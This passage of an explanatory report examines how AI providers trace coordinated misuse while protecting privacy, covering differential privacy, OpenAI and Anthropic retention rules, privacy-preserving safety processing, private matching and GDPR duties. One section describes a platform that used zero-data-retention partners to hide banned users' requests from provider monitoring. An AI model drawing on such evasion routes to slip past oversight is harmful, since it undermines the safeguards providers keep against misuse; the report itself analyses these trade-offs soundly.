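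Suppose each conversation contributes one keyword, $\varepsilon$ is 1, and a keyword needs a noisy count of at least 20 to appear. With the usual kind of noise, a patient's name that occurs once has about a 1 in 357 million chance of appearing. "Tram", with a count of 40, will almost certainly appear. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study that used Urania, points out that this protection doesn't depend on a model recognising that the name is private.

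When Annamalai and colleagues ran their attack on Urania, the share of correct answers fell to between 15% and 51% at $\varepsilon=25$, depending on the models. At $\varepsilon=50$, it was between 58% and 100%. Both settings are much too weak to give a meaningful guarantee, since $e^{25}$ is about 72 billion. The noise still protected patients better than Clio's audit had.

According to the Google study, evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to non-private ones, but Annamalai and colleagues say it covers substantially fewer topics. Urania's guarantee also applies to only one conversation at a time. For someone with ten conversations about the same illness, the factor at $\varepsilon=1$ grows from 2.7 to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

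### Why a private method can't name the accounts

Differential privacy conflicts directly with enforcement. Suppose the guarantee covered everything in an account, and the published result was a list of accounts to ban. If one customer joined the tram campaign while everyone else's behaviour stayed the same, the chance that the list named that customer could rise only by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, ignoring $\delta$:

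$$P(\text{named}\mid\text{campaign})\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{named}\mid\text{innocent})$$

Differential privacy strong enough to hide every customer's behaviour would also prevent the provider from identifying which customers to ban. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the list could include at most 0.27% of campaign accounts. To catch 90% of them at the same false positive rate, the provider would need an $\varepsilon$ of at least 6.8, which allows one customer's behaviour to make a result 900 times as likely.

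Providers can still use a private method as a first step. It could show that unusually many conversations ask for complaints about one tram line, without revealing whose they are. Staff could then decide whether the pattern justifies an ordinary search of the accounts, and record who approved the search and why. This would spare most customers a search that links results to their names, but the noise added to protect privacy would hide small campaigns. The provider would also have to keep the conversations until staff had decided.

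### How long providers keep conversations

These are the main retention rules that OpenAI and Anthropic had published by November 2026:

| Service | How long the provider keeps prompts and outputs | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT consumer accounts | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Security and legal reasons |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse | Legal duties, or protecting the service or other people from harm |
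| OpenAI API with zero data retention | Not in those logs | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Claude Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days, then automatic deletion | Safety investigations, legal duties, temporary zero-retention agreements |
| Other Claude models for businesses | According to the customer's agreement and settings | Depends on the agreement |

The 30-day retention period for OpenAI's API covers only abuse logs. Some features also store conversations so that a customer's software can continue them, and OpenAI keeps those until the customer deletes them. Zero data retention requires approval, and OpenAI can withdraw it from a particular customer for certain models, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep content that its software flags and let staff review it.

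Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule in June 2026 for businesses that had used zero data retention. It already kept chats from consumer plans. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule exists because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated safety flag, and a log they can't alter records each access.

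Many businesses objected to the rule. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can temporarily use zero data retention with Fable models for their own internal software while Anthropic introduces a replacement.

### Misuse of zero data retention

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the platform serving virus researchers in unsupported countries had used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content of the researchers' requests. After the bans in May, the platform's users still reached Claude through partners with zero-data-retention arrangements.

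Under zero data retention, software can still check each request as it arrives, and the investigation began when such a check blocked a request for help with a grant application. But without stored content, investigators can't compare that request with earlier ones. The platform's developers also used accounts that zero data retention didn't cover, which probably left more evidence.

Anthropic concludes that providing its models safely in biology requires some data retention and checks on customers' identities. The case supports this for high-risk research, but it doesn't show that every business needs to accept data retention, or how common this kind of misuse is.

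OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to detect patterns without holding readable copies of customers' conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which software examines related interactions in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that stores the data in the customer's cloud account and sends alerts to the customer.

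Alerting the customer suits a bank whose API key someone has stolen, because the bank wants to know and can investigate. It works less well when the customer is running the misuse, since an alert would only warn the firm that its activity had been noticed. OpenAI can act on the signal it receives, but without the conversations it would have difficulty ruling out a false alarm. Keeping each customer's data entirely separate would also make it harder to link forty accounts posing as forty different customers.

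### What restrictions can and can't fix

Limiting employees' access to conversations reduces the risk that they read them out of curiosity or pass them on. Encryption and secure hardware can enforce some of these limits, so customers don't have to rely only on a company's promises. But software still has to process the content to find a pattern, and whoever controls that software decides what it looks for. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges for such systems.

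Deleting records sooner reduces how much a thief or a court can obtain, but it also gives investigators less time. Suppose the tram firm generates comments for three weeks and posts each one a week later. When the last comment appears, the first output is 28 days old, so a provider that deletes records after 30 days has two days left to find the campaign before it starts losing evidence.

A court order can also override a deletion rule. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation to keep new chats lasted until September.

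Private matching lets two organisations compare data without showing each other everything. With private set intersection, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic could learn which banned email addresses appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. This method works best for exact matches. Related techniques can compare encrypted embeddings, which would let a newspaper check a comment without showing it to the AI provider, but they require much more computation.

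All of these techniques still reveal the result of the match. A partner could enter every phone number in a town to find out which ones were on the other company's list, so the companies would still need to limit what each can submit. Private matching also requires the provider to keep data to match against, and a correct match still identifies the author.

### Duties under EU data protection law

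The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to providers that offer their models to people in the EU. It covers hashes and embeddings if the provider can connect them to a person. It still covers data after the provider replaces names with account numbers.

Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal basis for tracing. It will often rely on its legitimate interests, which means showing that the processing is necessary and that customers' interests don't outweigh its own. The GDPR recognises preventing fraud as a legitimate interest. Processing political opinions or health information requires a further, narrower justification. This matters for tracing influence campaigns, because a search for comments against a tram line may also collect residents' political views.

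The provider must collect only the data it needs, keep it no longer than necessary, and protect it. The chance that data might be useful one day is a poor reason to store everyone's outputs for years. The provider must also tell people what it does with their data and on what basis, which is one purpose of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*. Before searching customers' conversations on a large scale, the provider will usually have to assess the risks in writing.

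Customers can ask for a copy of their data, have errors corrected, request deletion and object to the processing. These rights have exceptions, so the tram firm couldn't necessarily force a provider to erase evidence against it. The provider may also withhold details that would expose another customer.

The law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A ban that cuts off someone's livelihood could qualify. Where the law allows such a decision, the customer can usually contest it and ask for a person to review it, which also protects against wrongful bans.

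When a business sends its customers' data through an API, the business usually decides how that data may be used, and the provider has to follow its instructions. To search the data for campaigns, the provider therefore needs either permission in the contract or its own legal basis.
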